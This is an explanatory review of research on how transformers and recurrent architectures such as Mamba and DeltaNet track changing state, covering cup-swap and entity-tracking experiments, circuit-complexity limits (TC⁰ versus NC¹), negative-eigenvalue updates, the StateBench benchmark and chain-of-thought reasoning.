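An arrangement's parity is whether producing it takes an odd or even number of swaps. Three objects have six possible arrangements, three odd and three even, so knowing the parity rules out half of them.

The share of positions at which probes could read the arrangement grew roughly exponentially with depth, as the last two rows predict. To find out what the networks used, Li and colleagues changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, and so the final arrangement. They restored the original vectors at the first few positions in one layer and checked whether the original answer came back. If the network combines changes in pairs, the effect of the first rearrangement reaches the second position after one layer, the fourth after two and the eighth after three. Restoring fewer positions than that should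 have no effect. The number of positions they had to restore grew in this way.

Some networks combined rearrangements in pairs from the start. Others first computed the parity, using heads that attended to the odd rearrangements, and then worked out the rest in pairs. In this second group, restoring too few positions in a middle layer produced an arrangement with the wrong parity. The second group's vectors for the six arrangements of three objects formed a triangular prism, with the odd arrangements at one end and the even ones at the other.

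Li and colleagues found no network that worked step by step and none that did everything at once, although a transformer could do the latter with three objects. They caution that a network using a given procedure must show the signs they looked for, but a network using a different procedure might show them too. However, two very different methods gave the same classification for each network, so the overall finding seems secure for this task.

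Which procedure a network learns seems to depend partly on chance, since two runs that differed only in the order of the training examples could end up with different ones. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two. Pythia models usually learned the plain pairwise procedure if they had been pretrained and computed parity first if they hadn't, and size made little difference. Li and colleagues could also influence which procedure a network learned by training it on another task first. Untrained networks always learned the pairwise procedure if they were first trained to predict artificial documents in which certain tokens tended to occur together. Training them first to predict parity led to the other procedure, and training them first on random tokens had no effect.

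Networks that used only pairs learned faster than the other kind and tended to do better on longer sequences. Both kinds were perfect up to about their training length and then failed abruptly, so neither had learned a rule that works at any length.

Both procedures recompute the arrangement from the history at every position, using stored partial results. The models were small and old, and they were trained with the correct arrangement supplied after every token. Ordinary text rarely includes this information, so a model reading a story may not do anything similar.

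### Looking up a fact by its label

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, answers questions about the simplest stories, in which nothing changes after its first mention. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains.

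According to Prakash and colleagues, the model gives each character, object and drink a label for its place in the order of mention, and then uses the labels to find the answer:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the vector at *Carla* marks her as the second character, and the vector at *cup* marks it as the second object.
2. In layers 33 to 38, the vector at *coffee* contains copies of both labels, along with its own label as the second drink.
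3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, and copies of their labels reach the last position by layer 34. Attention matches them with the copies at *coffee* and brings back the label "second drink".
4. Between layers 52 and 56, attention matches this label with the one at *coffee* and brings back the word itself.

A lookback is a retrieval in which the model copies the same label both to the position it will later retrieve from and to the position where it does the retrieving. With an induction head, the model stores a clue only at the first of these positions.

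The best evidence comes from a test that used a second story, which mentioned Carla first and gave her tea. Researchers ran the model on this story and copied the vector at the last position into the run on the original story. When the vector came from after layer 56, the answer changed from *coffee* to *tea*, as it would if the vector contained the word. When it came from layers 34 to 52, the answer changed to *beer*, which is wrong for both stories. We would predict this surprising answer if the vector contained only the label "first drink", because the first drink in the original story is beer. Both effects were consistent across 80 stories.

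It isn't obvious why the model visits *coffee* twice, since the first visit already finds the right token. The labels also explain only part of how the model retrieves the answer. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes two other ways. One goes directly from the name in the question to the item mentioned with it. The other uses a pointer to one particular word and fails if that word isn't in the context.

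If the story adds that Bob can see what Carla does, the model needs another lookback to work out that he also knows about the coffee. Prakash and colleagues ran the model on two versions of a story, one in which Bob could see her and one in which he couldn't, and copied vectors between them. Copying the vectors for the sentence about what he could see affected the answer in layers 10 to 23, and copying those for the question affected it after layer 31. In the layers between, copying either set alone had no effect, but copying both did. This suggests that the question retrieves something from the sentence in those layers. What it retrieves is less certain, though the evidence so far points to Carla's label.

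All of these are lookups of old facts. The labels are computed results, but nothing replaces the record at *coffee* with a newer one.

### Boxes whose contents change

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, used stories in which the contents of boxes change. A shortened example might read: *The peach is in Box 1 and the jar is in Box 2. Put the watch into Box 1. Remove the jar from Box 2. Box 1 contains the*. The model should name the peach and the watch. The full stories have seven boxes and can include several operations.

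If the model kept an up-to-date record of all the boxes, the vector at the final *the* might contain it. Tang and colleagues trained probes on CodeLlama 13B, a 2023 model, to predict where each object was. For objects the story had mentioned, these probes were right less than 30% of the time, with chance at about 12%. Probes that only had to predict whether an object was in the box in the question were right almost 90% of the time, with chance at 50%. A record could also be spread over earlier positions, where a probe at the end would miss it, but the researchers couldn't read the updated contents from the sentences describing the operations either.

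They also checked whether the model applied the operations one by one in successive layers. If it had, a box's earlier contents should have become readable in earlier layers than its final contents, but they didn't. The model appears to collect the relevant facts in parallel once it knows which box the question is about.

The operations work in different ways. Putting the watch into Box 1 has much the same effect as saying at the start that it is there. Some heads connect the watch with the box, and when the model reaches the question, other heads again do a lookup, using position labels to retrieve both the peach and the watch.

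Given *Remove the jar*, the model attaches a tag to *jar* in its early layers, which makes that word less likely in the answer. When Tang and colleagues erased the tag, the model named the jar again. Probes could also detect the removal at the box number, but erasing it there had no effect. The tag that affects the answer therefore records that the jar is gone, but not which box it came from. Moving an object adds the same kind of tag and also links the object to its new box.

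In the original test, each object appears in only one box, so the difference never shows. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 stories for each of three situations where the difference should show. The table shows how often the models treated the object as gone when it was still there.

| Story | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
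| Remove the pill from Box 0, while Box 3 also has a pill | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1, then put it into Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

Failures that researchers predict from a mechanism before testing for them are good evidence that they have understood it. When they erased the tag in the failed cases, the smaller model named the object again in 66% and 73% of the first two kinds of story, but in only 24% of the third, where it also has to get the order of events right. Llama 3.1 70B almost never failed on the third kind, so it must have some way of handling order that the tag alone doesn't provide. (The first kind is a little unfair, since the instruction makes no sense.)

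In every case, the model works out the answer from old mentions and tags when the question is asked, and doesn't pass on an updated list of what is in each box. Tang and colleagues contrast this with the layer-by-layer combining that Li and colleagues found, and suspect that the difference arises because the operations in their own task name the objects. That seems right. After *Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1*, the apple is in Box 1 whatever happened before, so a model only has to find the last sentence that mentions the apple. But if the left and middle cups are swapped, you can't tell where the ball is unless you know where it was before.

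Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, tested a swap of this kind in plain English. Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The model is told to swap the items in R and S, then asked what R contains. It could update the pairs immediately, so that R is paired with the sock. Or it could keep the original pairs, store the fact that R and S were swapped, and retrieve the item paired with S when asked about R.

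The second description fits better. In Gemma 2 9B, information about the sock reached the answer directly from its first mention, without passing through the names of the boxes. The researchers also copied in vectors from a run with a different answer. Doing this at the end of the swap sentence affected only the answer about R, while doing it at the last position before the answer had a stronger effect for all three boxes. So the model had stored something about the swap before the question, but not a complete new arrangement.

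A circuit of 38 of the model's 672 attention heads answered correctly 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of heads. One group of heads in the circuit seems to select the position to attend to. When Oh and Demberg made these heads attend as they would in a story where the answer was in the other position, the score of *rabbit* rose sharply. Replacing the objects in the second story without changing where the answer was had almost no effect. The same group had this role in Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, but not clearly in Llama 3.2 3B.

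This mechanism looks up an old fact at an updated address. With one swap, finding the new address takes one step. If later swaps involve the same boxes, the model has to combine the changes of address, which is the cup problem again. Oh and Demberg added a distracting second swap in one experiment but left longer sequences to future work.

### When the result comes too late

All of these mechanisms need each intermediate result to be ready before a later layer reads it. In the parity example, the eighth position reads the fourth position's result in the third layer, so that result must be ready by the end of the second. A network can learn this timing when it is trained on a fixed task, but in ordinary text the number of layers needed to reach a conclusion varies from sentence to sentence.

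In *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) tested whether late conclusions cause mistakes like the one about Fred's bank and the ATM. They gave Gemma 2 9B a cue such as *I am holding a fishing rod*, followed by *I see a bank*, and asked whether the bank was a geographical feature or a financial institution. They also tested cues that changed a country's capital or indicated whether a soldier was a man or a woman. The model got credit only if it answered two opposite yes-or-no questions correctly, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Adding up to five unrelated sentences from Wikipedia made the model much less accurate on all three kinds of cue.

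They describe these errors as a race between the model settling the meaning at *bank* and the positions in the question reading it. Once those positions have read from *bank*, later improvements there no longer affect the answer.

Several results support this. The model's eventual answer became readable at the last position around layer 20, about halfway through the network. When the researchers prevented other tokens from attending to the cue in the first half of the layers, the model became less accurate. Doing so in later layers had no effect. They also took the model's own vector at *bank* from different layers and had the model describe its meaning. The correct meaning appeared at a later layer when the context contained unrelated sentences.

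The strongest evidence comes from moving a vector from a later layer back to an earlier one. When Lepori and colleagues did this at the word *bank*, the model answered more questions correctly. The vector might have improved only because it went through some layers twice, so they repeated the test while holding it fixed in the layers between, and the improvement was similar. They counted a pair of questions as solved if any choice of layers worked, which makes the gains look larger than a practical method could achieve. But random changes to the vector helped much less, even with many tries for each pair.

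In this mechanism, the model looks up a fact it hasn't finished computing. This doesn't explain every error, because in some failures the vector at *bank* didn't show the right meaning in any layer. Lepori and colleagues suggest adding connections from later layers back to earlier ones, so that the next token could use a settled meaning from the start. That would let a model pass on an updated value in the full sense, but as Mozer and colleagues point out, the network could then no longer process all the positions of a training text in parallel.

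## Which changes a model can track

A transformer can follow 100 cup swaps in a few layers because it can combine swaps in pairs. Some kinds of change can't be shortened this way, and a network may never learn a shortcut that it could use.

### Running out of layers

Mozer and colleagues argue that an ordinary transformer must eventually lose track of a changing situation. If it derives each new state from the previous one, it must compute each state at least one layer above the last. Once the situation has changed as many times as the network has layers, no layer is left to compute the next state.

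The argument holds for a network that makes one update at a time, but Mozer and colleagues accept that some kinds of update allow shortcuts. They also point out that a state can have separate parts. If a story follows two people around a city, neither person's moves add steps to the other's chain of updates.

Liu and colleagues had already proved that the number of layers only has to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proved the same for a more realistic transformer. It also calculated that 32 layers can handle inputs of up to 107 symbols, and that 80 layers, as in Llama 3.1 70B, can handle about 440,000.

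These figures imply that each doubling of the length takes four more layers, whereas computing parity by pairs takes only one more. The general construction needs more layers because it has to work for every automaton, use the same weights at every length, and clear old results out of the residual stream before reusing the space. Liu and colleagues' earlier proof avoided these difficulties by allowing different weights for each length and leaving out residual connections.

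Merrill and Sabharwal's proof still uses idealized attention, divided equally among the highest-scoring positions. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not that Llama has learned them. Mozer and colleagues rightly object that the proof concerns only what someone could construct, but Merrill and Sabharwal also trained transformers on hard automata and report that the depth needed for successful training closely matched the theory.

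### What fixed depth rules out

Claims that a transformer can't track something usually come from the theory of circuits. A circuit here is a loop-free network of simple gates that each output 0 or 1. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

A problem is in the class TC⁰ if circuits of one fixed depth can solve it at every input length. The number of gates may grow with the input length, but no faster than some fixed power of it. Each gate can take any number of inputs and output 1 if at least $k$ of them are 1.

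Parity is in TC⁰. For eight bits, the first layer has one gate that checks for at least one 1, another that checks for at least two, and so on up to eight. If five of the bits are 1s, gates one to five are on, three of them odd-numbered and two even-numbered. The second layer checks whether more odd-numbered than even-numbered gates are on. A thousand bits would need more gates but still only two layers.

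In the class NC¹, each gate has at most two inputs, but the depth can grow with the logarithm of the length of the input. A circuit that combines changes in pairs stays within these limits, so tracking the state of any finite-state machine is in NC¹. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹, because a tree of two-input gates can do the counting. Most researchers believe that NC¹ contains problems that TC⁰ doesn't, but nobody has proved it.

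Earlier work proved that a transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in TC⁰, assuming that the number of digits in its calculations grows slowly with the input's length. Following five objects through arbitrary rearrangements is one of the hardest problems in NC¹, because a TC⁰ solution to it would give TC⁰ solutions to every other problem in NC¹. This means, as Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) explain in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, that if the two classes differ, no transformer of fixed depth can follow five cups through sequences of every length. The same holds for tracking a chessboard from a list of moves that gives only the starting and ending squares.

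Three cups are easier to track. If they stand in a circle, every arrangement is a rotation of the original order or of its mirror image. A network can first count how many of the changes so far reversed the order, which is the parity problem. It can then add up the rotations, treating each one as clockwise or counterclockwise depending on that parity. Both steps only require counting. Four cups also break down into steps of this kind. With five cups, the 60 arrangements that an even number of swaps can produce don't break down this way.

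Only claims of impossibility depend on the assumption that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Proofs that a network *can* do something, including Merrill and Sabharwal's proof about logarithmic depth, hold without it. Their claim that the depth has to grow depends on the assumption, as does the claim in the abstract of *The Illusion of State* that Mamba and similar models are "provably unable" to track chess moves accurately, although the abstract omits this condition.

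These limits also concern a single network that has to handle sequences of every length. If a model fails after ten swaps, the TC⁰ limit is a poor explanation, because most current models have more than enough layers to track ten swaps.

### Recurrence that adds no power

One might expect a recurrent model to escape these limits, since it updates a stored state at every token. Merrill and colleagues show that Mamba and its predecessor S4 don't. Both use the update $h_i = A_i h_{i-1} + B_i x_i$. If we substitute each earlier state into the next, the result is

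$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} \Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i} A_k\Big) B_j x_j$$

In S4, every $A$ is the same matrix, so the product is a power of that matrix. In Mamba, $A$ depends on the input but is diagonal, so it multiplies each entry of the state by a separate number. Threshold circuits of fixed depth can compute powers of a fixed matrix, multiply long sequences of numbers, and add up the terms. A layer can therefore be computed in TC⁰ however many tokens it has processed, and so can any fixed number of layers.

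An earlier paper claimed that linear models of this type can simulate any recurrent network. Merrill and colleagues explain that its proof used infinitely many layers.

They also trained S4, Mamba, transformers and ordinary recurrent networks on three tasks with 60 possible states each, so that the tasks differed in structure rather than size. The hardest task involved rearrangements of five objects. A recurrent network needed only one layer to learn it, but the other designs didn't learn it with a fixed number of layers. Those designs also did worse than recurrent networks on easier tasks that no known limit rules out, so the known limits can't explain all of the difference.

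Mamba's hidden state fits Kalman's definition, and the model computes each value from the previous one, so calling the state an "illusion" goes too far if it means that Mamba has none. The word better describes the assumption that such an update must give the model more computational power than a transformer.

Merrill and colleagues then let the model compute a full matrix $A$ from each input. With three cups, this matrix can swap the first two entries of the state:

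$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \\ c \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} b \\ a \\ c \end{pmatrix}$$

The product of two swap matrices depends on their order, as it should. With this change, a single layer learned the five-object task.

### Negative eigenvalues

*Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) presents a repair that requires less computation: allowing negative eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that it leaves on the same line. A negative eigenvalue reverses the vector's direction.

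Parity shows why the multiplier's sign matters. If the state is a single number that starts at 1, and the model multiplies it by −1 for each 1 it reads and leaves it unchanged for each 0, the state's sign gives the parity of the 1s read so far. Mamba's multipliers lie between 0 and 1, so they can shrink the state but cannot change its sign.

In DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet, the update multiplies the part of the state that lies along the current key by $1-\beta$, where $\beta$ is the write strength. With the usual limit of $\beta \le 1$, this factor can't be negative. Raising the limit to 2 fixes this by allowing factors as low as $-1$.

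Suppose the state is (3, 5), the key is $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, and the model writes no new value. With $\beta = 2$, the update multiplies the state by

$$I - 2kk^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the result is (5, 3), an exact swap. With $\beta = 1$, the same key gives (4, 4). The two values have merged, and nothing in the state shows which was which.

Grazzi and colleagues also proved that a linear recurrent model without negative eigenvalues can't recognize parity. According to *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, that proof assumes exact arithmetic, and rounding can get around it. With two decimal places, the matrix

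$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}$$

turns (0.12, 0.15) into (0.11, 0.16), and then turns (0.11, 0.16) back into (0.12, 0.15). In exact arithmetic, applying $A$ a second time would change nothing. The rounding errors produce a two-state counter. It is a clever counterexample, but it doesn't show that trained models count this way.

### Finite machines and arbitrary updates

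A DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues still trains in parallel, because the product of several of its matrices is another matrix of the same size. This is hard to reconcile with Mozer and colleagues' claim that full state tracking requires sequential processing during training. They hold that any model that can process the whole context in parallel is limited in how it updates state.

They list the negative-eigenvalue models among the promising directions, and their claim still holds if it is about *arbitrary* update functions. A Gated DeltaNet with $\beta$ up to 2 can follow any machine with a fixed number of states over an input of any length. It can't necessarily run a program whose memory grows with the input. Complexity theorists believe, again without proof, that some of these programs take many steps no matter how much of the work is done in parallel.

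The table compares what the designs can express under idealized assumptions. A finite machine can have a very large number of states, since 100 bits of memory are enough for $2^{100}$. The proofs show that a suitable network exists for each machine, but it could be far too large to build.

| Design | Trains on all positions in parallel | Follows any finite machine at any length |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with fixed depth | Yes | No, if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ |
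| Transformer that repeats layers more often for longer inputs | Yes | Yes |
| Mamba | Yes | No, if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ |
| Gated DeltaNet, $\beta$ up to 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary recurrent network | No | Yes |

The second row describes a looped transformer, which runs the same block of layers several times. Mozer and colleagues say that looping doesn't allow indefinite tracking, because each new state still has to be computed at a greater depth than the last. This is correct for a network that makes one update at a time. But Merrill and Sabharwal prove their result for looped transformers, and for a finite machine the number of loops only has to grow with the logarithm of the length. Going from 1,000 symbols to a million doubles the length about ten times.

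Making the network wider is a much worse substitute for depth. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a network of fixed depth would need its width to grow faster than any power of the input length.

Feedback transformers have the connections from deep layers back to shallow ones that Lepori and colleagues suggested. These connections remove the limit that the number of layers puts on the number of updates, but training has to process the positions in order. Some designs speed this up by processing each block of tokens in parallel and passing a state only from block to block. Mozer and colleagues suggest matching the blocks to linguistic units, such as sentences. They also suggest training an ordinary transformer first and adding the recurrent connections late, so that only the last part of training is slow.

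### Four kinds of change

Research on state tracking has focused on five-object swaps because they are theoretically hard, but most changes in ordinary text are simpler. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* sorts changes into four levels, each including the ones before it. Lines of code illustrate the levels well.

| Change | Example | How to find the current value of `x` |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | `let x = 4` | Find its only assignment |
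| Reassignment | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | Find its latest assignment |
| Self-reference | `x = x + 5` | Add up the changes since the last assignment |
| Swap | `x, y = y, x` | Follow the value from one variable to another |

At the third level, values wrap around after a maximum, like the hours on a clock, which keeps the number of states finite. Parity is the simplest case, with a maximum of 1. The levels come from a 1965 theorem by Krohn and Rhodes, which shows how to break any finite machine down into basic components. A machine belongs to the third level or below if each of its components only overwrites values or counts in a cycle of prime length.

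What a transformer can express at every length depends on the precision of its arithmetic. With a fixed number of bits, a softmax transformer can handle all constants and, with some rounding methods, some reassignments. Extra precision in the attention calculation guarantees more of the second level, but not all of it. With idealized attention and precision that grows with the length, a transformer can reach the third level, but no further if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

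Reassignment causes trouble even though the model only has to find the last place where `x` received a value, probably because softmax attention can't stay sharp over an unlimited length. A recurrent layer can instead overwrite the old value. A Gated DeltaNet with $\beta$ limited to 1 can handle every reassignment problem and, because of rounding, some cases of self-reference.

### What training finds

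The same researchers built a benchmark called StateBench to compare these levels. They started with sequences that mix reassignments and swaps and derived three easier versions of each. For example, they replaced a swap with an instruction that assigns the value directly. All four versions have the same number of variables and the same number of changes, so differences in accuracy are more likely to come from the kind of change.

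Models with 275 million parameters were trained on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments, then tested on sequences of up to 64,000. This setup distinguishes between what an architecture can express, what it learns in training, and what still works on longer sequences.

| Change | Transformers | Gated DeltaNet, $\beta$ up to 1 | Gated DeltaNet, $\beta$ up to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Learned, but fails on longer sequences | Works up to 64,000 | Works up to 64,000 |
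| Reassignment | Learned, but fails on longer sequences | Works up to 64,000 | Works up to 64,000 |
| Self-reference | Fails on longer sequences | Works up to 64,000 | Works up to 64,000 |
| Swap | Not fully learned | Learned, but fails just beyond 256 | Learned, but fails beyond about 2,500 |

One transformer used rotary position encoding, a common way to represent relative position, and kept working up to about ten times its training length on the easier levels. The other had no position encoding and got worse as soon as sequences passed 256 assignments. Hybrids of attention and Gated DeltaNet layers behaved much like their recurrent layers.

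In the last column, the architecture can express a solution that works at every length, but training found one that works at the training lengths and breaks down at about ten times those lengths. In the middle column, the model without negative eigenvalues handled self-reference perfectly over 64,000 changes, although Grazzi and colleagues' proof gave reason to doubt that it would.

Li and colleagues' small transformers learned to follow five objects, but their training gave them the correct arrangement after every token. StateBench gives the values only at the end, so the network has less help in discovering the intermediate steps.

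Siems, Grazzi and colleagues tested the effect of such help in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026). They turned the cup game into transcripts of interactive Python sessions, in which commands rearrange five variables and occasional print statements show part of the current arrangement. They trained the models on these transcripts with ordinary next-token prediction.

Qwen3-0.6B, a small pretrained transformer, could follow simple swaps after training on sessions of 64 commands if the print statements came often. Its accuracy fell quickly as the print statements were spaced further apart, up to one every four commands. When each command could rearrange all five variables at once, the model failed with any gap between print statements.

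They also trained three kinds of model from scratch, each with 280 million parameters, on sessions of up to 64 commands with print statements up to eight commands apart. DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues learned the task in all five training runs and still worked on longer sessions with wider gaps between print statements. Neither DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues nor the transformer learned the task reliably.

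In one trained DeltaNet, a single head in layer 12 consistently set $\beta$ close to 2, the value that turns an update into a swap. When Siems and colleagues scaled that head's $\beta$ down to the ordinary range, the model could no longer track the variables. Scaling any other head in the layer made no difference. So in this case training produced the mechanism that the theory describes.

Real programs are harder to track because a reader can't always see which change took place. Suppose a program runs `if random() < 0.5: a, b = b, a` and then prints `a`, which still has its original value. After the first line, the original and swapped orders have probabilities (½, ½). The printed value rules out the swapped order, which leaves (½, 0), and dividing by the total gives the correct belief, (1, 0).

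A linear recurrence can set the second entry to zero, but it can't divide by a total that depends on its own state. If the program repeats these two lines and gets the same result each time, the first entry halves with each repetition and is below one millionth after 20. The ratio between the entries is still right, and a later stage of the network could rescale them, but a computer with limited precision will eventually round the first entry to zero. A nonlinear recurrent network can rescale at every step.

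This gives some support to Mozer and colleagues' case for sequential updates, although the problem here comes from precision rather than a proven limit on parallel computation. Siems and colleagues also note that such repairs have so far produced only modest gains on real-world tasks.

### Pretrained and frontier models

A model trained on ordinary text does much worse at state tracking than one trained specifically for it. The StateBench paper tested the transformer Olmo 3 7B and a hybrid version whose recurrent layers allow negative eigenvalues. The models had to pick the correct final state from five options. Both did well on constants. On reassignment, both scored about 90% before declining on longer sequences. On swaps, both were at chance at every length, as were all the smaller pretrained models. The hybrid's architecture can follow swaps, but the model did not learn to do so from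 ordinary training.

These scores also overstate typical performance, because they count only each model's best result across six wordings of the same problem. Models did better when the problem resembled a well-known long-context test than when it described cells in a spreadsheet.

The researchers also tested four frontier models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna) by asking them to write out the final state. All four did well on constants and reassignment, but their accuracy on self-reference and swaps fell to chance as the inputs grew to between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

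To find out whether the harder levels matter outside a benchmark, the researchers measured the sensitivity of short Python functions from a test of code understanding. A program's sensitivity is the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could affect the final output. In StateBench, the median is 0.08 for the two easier levels and about 0.75 for the two harder ones. Many of the Python functions had very high sensitivity, and many had very low. The researchers conclude that understanding real code often requires the harder kinds of tracking. The measurements don't fully support that conclusion, because a short program such as `y = x + 1` followed by `z = 2 * y` is sensitive at every step without cycling or swapping anything.

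*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) tested older models on much shorter problems, with at most ten changes. In one task, three people swap the objects they are holding, so the model has to follow the swaps. In another, each switch turns particular lights on or off. This is reassignment, because a switch that turns a light off does so whether or not the light was on.

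Without instructions to reason in writing, Llama 3 70B was right about the objects every time after one swap, but only 38% of the time after three, when guessing would be right about a third of the time. It was right about the lights 92% of the time after three changes and 68% after ten, when guessing would be right about half the time. The model did better on the lights, as the four levels predict, although the two tasks also differ in their wording.

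GPT-4o was almost perfect on both tasks, but this is weak evidence of what it can track internally. It was probably writing out the steps, because its answers grew longer as the number of changes increased, even when it wasn't asked for reasoning. All of these models are now outdated.

Rezaee and colleagues also found that models that wrote out their reasoning did better when people moved a given number of units along a line than when people swapped places. The models often added up one person's moves and ignored everyone else's, which doesn't work for swaps.

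Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WMIP*, tested 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. To limit written steps, they asked for a single number and allowed only 16 tokens. In a typical problem, Leo, James and Carol start with some points, then gain, lose or give away a few at a time. The models got 84.9% of single additions and subtractions right, but only 31.7% of problems with three to seven changes. With 50 or more changes, no model scored above 10%.

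The order of the changes doesn't affect the answer here, so the problem is easier than tracking swaps among five objects. The limits of TC⁰ therefore can't explain why a model fails after five additions.

Some of the errors had nothing to do with tracking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored zero on the main problems while answering all the single-step questions correctly, and it hit the token limit on every longer problem. However, with 100 changes, 326 of the 360 answers from all models were properly formatted but wrong. The models also made mistakes when every change affected someone other than the person in the question. In that test, 86 of the 95 properly formatted answers from nine of the models were wrong, although the correct answer was the starting value.

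GPT-5.2 did best on the main problems, getting 56 of 60 right. When Hou and colleagues let the models write out their steps before answering, the average across all 18 rose from 31.7% to 88.0%.

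## Written and unwritten memory during generation

Hou and colleagues' models did much better when they wrote out their steps. The models were the same in both conditions, so the improvement came from the text they generated and then read. Researchers call this intermediate text a chain of thought.

### Back to the first layer

If GPT-2 small computes the ball's location in layer 10, later tokens can use the answer only in layers 11 and 12. Writing the answer down removes this restriction, because the final vector determines the next token, and that token's embedding enters the first layer at the next position. Mozer and colleagues describe this as recasting a deep representation as output tokens, which then become input to the model. All 12 layers are available again, so each written token can extend a chain of updates by up to 12 steps.

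Each generated token carries much less information than the vector used to choose it. The final vector in GPT-2 small has 768 numbers, while a choice among 50,257 tokens conveys at most 15.6 bits. Anything the model computes but doesn't write stays in the upper layers of the cache.

Suppose the cup game starts with objects A, B and C in that order. L swaps the left pair and R swaps the right pair, and the model writes the arrangement after each swap.

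| Step | Last written arrangement | Next swap | Model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABC | L | BAC |
| 2 | BAC | R | BCA |
| 3 | BCA | L | CBA |
| 4 | CBA | R | CAB |

At every step, attention has to find the latest arrangement and the next swap. The feedforward sublayers then look up the result in a table of 12 entries, one for each combination of six arrangements and two swaps. The hundredth swap needs no more layers than the first. The same is true with five objects, though the table is larger. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer of fixed depth can do the five-object task at every length without writing out intermediate arrangements.

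The same method works for any finite-state machine. A transformer can also evaluate a circuit of any depth by writing the output of one gate at a time and attending to the outputs that feed the next gate. A deeper circuit then requires more tokens instead of more layers. Merrill and Sabharwal formalized the argument for finite-state machines in 2024, and Zhiyuan Li and colleagues formalized the one for circuits.

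The written arrangement is updated state in the same sense as the parity machine's bit, since the model computes each value from the previous one. Levy and colleagues' description of tokens as the carrier of state fits this arrangement best. But a written mistake persists too. If each step is right 99% of the time, the chance that 100 steps in a row are right is 37%.

### Keeping the reasoning or redoing it

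A chain of thought gives the model more computation as it writes and leaves a record it can read later. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) separated these two effects in agents that act over many turns. In a chat format, generating reasoning had a large effect on how often the agents committed violations, and keeping that reasoning for later turns had a smaller one. Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,300 characters of reasoning per turn when its earlier reasoning was removed and about 3,600 when it was kept, probably because it was redoing the missing reasoning.

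In a plain-text format, keeping the earlier reasoning mattered for a different reason. Without it in the context, the models wrote fewer than 20 characters of reasoning in more than 80% of turns, compared with about 15% when it was kept. The earlier reasoning may have served mainly as an example to follow.

Redoing the work is possible only when the conclusion follows from something still in the context. A freely chosen number doesn't follow from anything.

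### Putting the reasoning before the document

A written conclusion comes after the text it is about, so the causal mask prevents it from changing that text's vectors. Zou and Tang (2026), in *Trace as State*, avoid this limit by starting again with the conclusions placed before the text.

Order could matter in the cup example because someone who knows where the ball starts has to track only one position, while someone who learns the starting position after the last swap has to know where every possible start would lead. With $m$ possible states, a sequence can map starts to ends in up to $m^m$ ways, so the memory needed can rise from $\log_2 m$ bits to $m \log_2 m$, or from two bits to eight for four states. The bound applies to a machine that reads each item once and can't return to it, whereas a transformer can revisit earlier items through attention. Zou and Tang present the bound as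 motivation for their method, not as a model of real tasks.

The method has three steps:

1. Run the model five times on the problem and save its reasoning without its final answers.
2. Cut each of the five traces to its first 50,000 characters.
3. Run the model again on a prompt that contains the traces, then the long document, then the question.

In the control condition, the same traces go between the document and the question. One of the benchmarks, GraphWalks, gives the model a long list of links in a network. In the Parents task, the model must find the nodes that link to a given node, and in the BFS task it must follow links outward to a given depth. The table shows the percentage of answers that were exactly right.

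| Task and model | First run | Traces after the document | Traces before it | Gain from order, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 29.2 | 43.0 | 81.8 | 38.8 (31.6 to 46.2) |
| Parents, Qwen 3.7 Max | 60.8 | 71.0 | 96.4 | 25.4 (17.6 to 33.6) |
| Parents, GLM-5.2 | 66.4 | 83.2 | 100.0 | 16.8 (10.4 to 23.8) |
| BFS, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 31.6 | 41.8 | 58.8 | 17.0 (11.0 to 23.4) |
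| BFS, Qwen 3.7 Max | 60.0 | 60.4 | 63.8 | 3.4 (1.0 to 6.4) |
| BFS, GLM-5.2 | 55.8 | 60.0 | 63.4 | 3.4 (−1.0 to 7.8) |

Across three benchmarks, putting the traces first scored better in 26 of 27 comparisons. In another benchmark, the model must find the right one among several similar requests earlier in a conversation. At about 256,000 tokens, the gain ranged from 4.4 points for Qwen (1.4 to 8.0) to 21.2 for GLM (14.4 to 28.2). On questions about a whole novel, traces in either place helped, but their order changed the score by only one or two points, which is too small a difference to draw a conclusion from with 20 questions.

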